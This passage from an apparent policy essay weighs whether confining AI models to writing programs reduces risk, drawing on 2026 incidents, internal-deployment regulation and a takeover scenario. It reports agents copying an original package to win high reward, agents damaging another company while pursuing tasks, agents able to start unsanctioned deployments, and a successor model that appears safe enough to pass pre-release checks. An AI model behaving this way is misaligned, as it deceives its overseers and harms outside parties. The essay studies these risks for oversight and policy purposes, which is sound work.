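The row on intended output undermines the common assumption that limiting what a model is meant to produce limits the harm it can do. OpenAI's agents were there only to produce an answer for a grader, which gave them less official influence on the world than a dispatch-writing generator would have. They still did damage at another company through the work they did to produce that answer. Persistence on long tasks, which helps a coding agent write a good program, also kept these agents going after it made sense to stop.

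OpenAI found that an agent asked to recreate a software package, a task much like design work, obtained the original, copied it into its answer and received a high reward. A reviewer reading that answer would have found nothing wrong with the code. OpenAI also found that complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training had reinforced it. A generator trained to write programs would learn from scores too, so it could acquire the same habits.

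Problems have also arisen in everyday internal work. In July 2026 OpenAI paused internal use of a new long-running model after incidents in which each step looked acceptable but the whole sequence led to an outcome staff would not have approved. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small deployments that ran without anyone's knowledge or permission, but not the means to make them highly robust.

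### What the incidents say about the two claims

The OpenAI incident is strong evidence that development risk remains even if deployed models are confined to design work. The company would have trained and tested its research models whatever rule it applied to its products, and OpenAI (2026) says it never intended to release the model that did most of the damage, so no deployment policy could have helped.

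The two incidents are weaker evidence that confinement adds risk. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell models that act directly, so neither incident allows a comparison between a confining developer and any other. Internal use is growing substantially without confinement because the models are useful for AI research. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's disclosures that its staff became four times as productive on average with its Mythos Preview model, and that the company used the model widely in the later stages of the model's development. Confinement would add to this use only if a developer also took over its customers' design work.

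There is better evidence that unreleased models get less protection. OpenAI had put its strongest safeguards on the products that customers use. Its *Preparedness Framework* required sufficient safeguards before deployment for a model that reached the "High" risk level, but required them during development as well only for a model that reached the "Critical" level. A developer that considered its confined generator undeployed could have left it lightly guarded without breaking such a rule.

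OpenAI has since tightened its practice and now requires monitoring of reasoning in all training and testing where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For the most severe alerts, staff have to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company also kept its largest planned training run on hold, at what it calls significant cost. By November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* described separate protections for research, internal deployment and external deployment. All of these measures reduce development risk, whether the finished model acts directly or writes programs.

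Outsiders find weaknesses that companies miss. Charnock and colleagues describe a METR employee who spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and discovered several new vulnerabilities. But outside access to unreleased models is limited and mostly voluntary. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that after the Hugging Face incident, three investigators from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. In METR's earlier study of four companies, any company could have withdrawn without public notice before approving the use of its information. METR also sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it couldn't firmly defend and didn't need for its conclusions. By contrast, anyone with an account can test a released model without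 asking its developer's permission.

A voluntary system can still produce useful information. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published in September 2026, includes six reports of unexpected or worrying behaviour from the previous six months. METR wants companies to log such cases systematically and open the most serious ones to independent investigation, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

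### How the law treats internal use

Delaney and colleagues compare three sets of rules that address models a company uses internally. California's SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act have nearly the same text.

| Rules | What developers must do about internal use | What the rules leave open | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including a model that gets around oversight, and report on it, normally every three months | Developers choose their own standard and then have to follow it | In force since January 2026 |
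| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same | Much the same | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| The EU's AI Act and its Code of Practice | Assess and reduce serious risks from development and use; under the Code, describe how they use a model to build or test others, and guard against theft by insiders or by the model itself | The Act doesn't state whether purely internal use counts, and the Code binds only companies that signed it | Already applies |

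New York has begun preparing to enforce its RAISE Act. On 10 November it opened a registration portal for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). These developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, and fines run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A week later the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*. A similar law in Illinois takes effect in 2027.

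California gives companies 15 days to report a critical incident, or 24 hours if somebody faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU's Code allows between two and 15 days, depending on severity. These deadlines help only after a company recognises that it has an incident. OpenAI took about eight weeks to understand what one of its teams had seen in May, which is longer than any of them allows.

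Constantin noted that the EU's reporting rules may not apply to the internal model that carried out most of the Hugging Face breach. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) explain that regulations often exempt "research" and cover "deployment" without a clear boundary between them. A company can run a model every day as part of its operations and still call the work research.

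A confined generator could fall on either side of that boundary. If a supplier runs one on its own computers and sends ambulance services only the programs it writes, the generator serves outside customers, but nobody outside the company uses it. Under SB 53 the supplier would probably owe the reports on internal use. It might not owe the report that developers must publish before releasing a model to the public, which includes risk assessments and any outside evaluators' part in them. The supplier could therefore face lighter and vaguer duties than a competitor that sold direct access to the same model. Lawmakers who wanted to encourage confinement might welcome that difference, but it relaxes the rules at the wrong stage if the main remaining danger is in development.

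Charnock and colleagues say that neither SB 53 nor the EU's Code specifies what developers should disclose about internal models. They propose a list including how long agents work without human direction, who has access, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. Regulators and trusted auditors could receive the details, with only summaries for the public. Delaney and colleagues propose that developers write a new risk report whenever they start using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. New York may go further with a proposal known as RAISE Act 2.0, which would let regulators scrutinise how companies develop models, require independent audits and potentially limit computing power, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026).

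### The gap between internal and public models

Companies have long used their best models before anyone else could. Delaney and colleagues report that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before releasing it in 2023. Anthropic was using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview internally by 24 February 2026. It announced the model six weeks later, on 7 April, and made it available only to a small group of cybersecurity partners.

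The length of the delay is only part of the gap. If models improve at a steady rate, then:

gap in ability = delay before release × rate of improvement

If models start improving three times as fast, a three-month delay in releasing them hides three times as much progress. Automated AI research could also lengthen the delay, since a company has less reason to release a model that would help its rivals catch up.

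AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment*, a post from mid-2026, argues that a wide gap is dangerous in itself. It describes how an AI system might eventually take control from people:

1. A company uses its best model internally to develop a more capable one.
2. If the internal model has harmful goals, or serves only a few people, it can pass those goals on to its successor.
3. The company releases the successor, which is by then capable of taking over.

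A check before step 3 comes late, because the successor may be good enough at appearing safe to pass it, and competition will push the company towards release. Step 1 is the decisive moment, and the public can't see it. Delaying the release also gives society less time to understand what models can do, limits access to the strongest ones to a few people, and keeps them from safety researchers and people who defend computer systems. The post tentatively advises against delaying public release unless development and internal use slow down too.

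The post takes several objections seriously. Releasing a model can help people build biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, so a delay probably reduces misuse in the short term. A company could also keep the gap wide on purpose to give defenders a head start, though this would take discipline and cost a lot of money. The objection it treats as plausibly the strongest is that rivals can use a released model to speed up their own research, which shortens the time everyone has to prepare. The post still concludes that release is usually better, though its author reports being far from confident. Its case rests on the claim that internal research shapes the goals of later models. The 2026 incidents don't test that claim, because in both the agents were trying to complete their assigned tasks.

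Confinement could narrow the danger at step 1 if a company applied it to its own research. The model would write training code, and people would read the code before running it. But running the code produces another neural network, which nobody can read. A reviewer might approve every line and still not know what the new model will do, because its behaviour depends on the training data and on what training happens to reward. Reviewing code also takes time, and Delaney and colleagues warn that automated research could move too fast for human oversight.

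A developer can enforce confinement to design work by keeping the model in-house and selling only the programs it writes, but the public then learns little about the model's other abilities. People who use an ambulance dispatch program, for example, can't tell from it that the model that wrote it can also break into a company's servers. If the developer gives customers the model itself, the public can learn more about its abilities, but the developer has to trust customers not to connect it to live systems.

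A developer could compromise by offering a service that takes a written brief and returns only a program. Outsiders could then send it briefs and study the results, while the model would act only on the developer's computers. They would still learn less than from free access. AI Futures Notes similarly expects releases to selected partners to miss most of the benefits of a public release. The service would also need to limit how often a customer can send a new brief, so that nobody could use it to run a system in real time.
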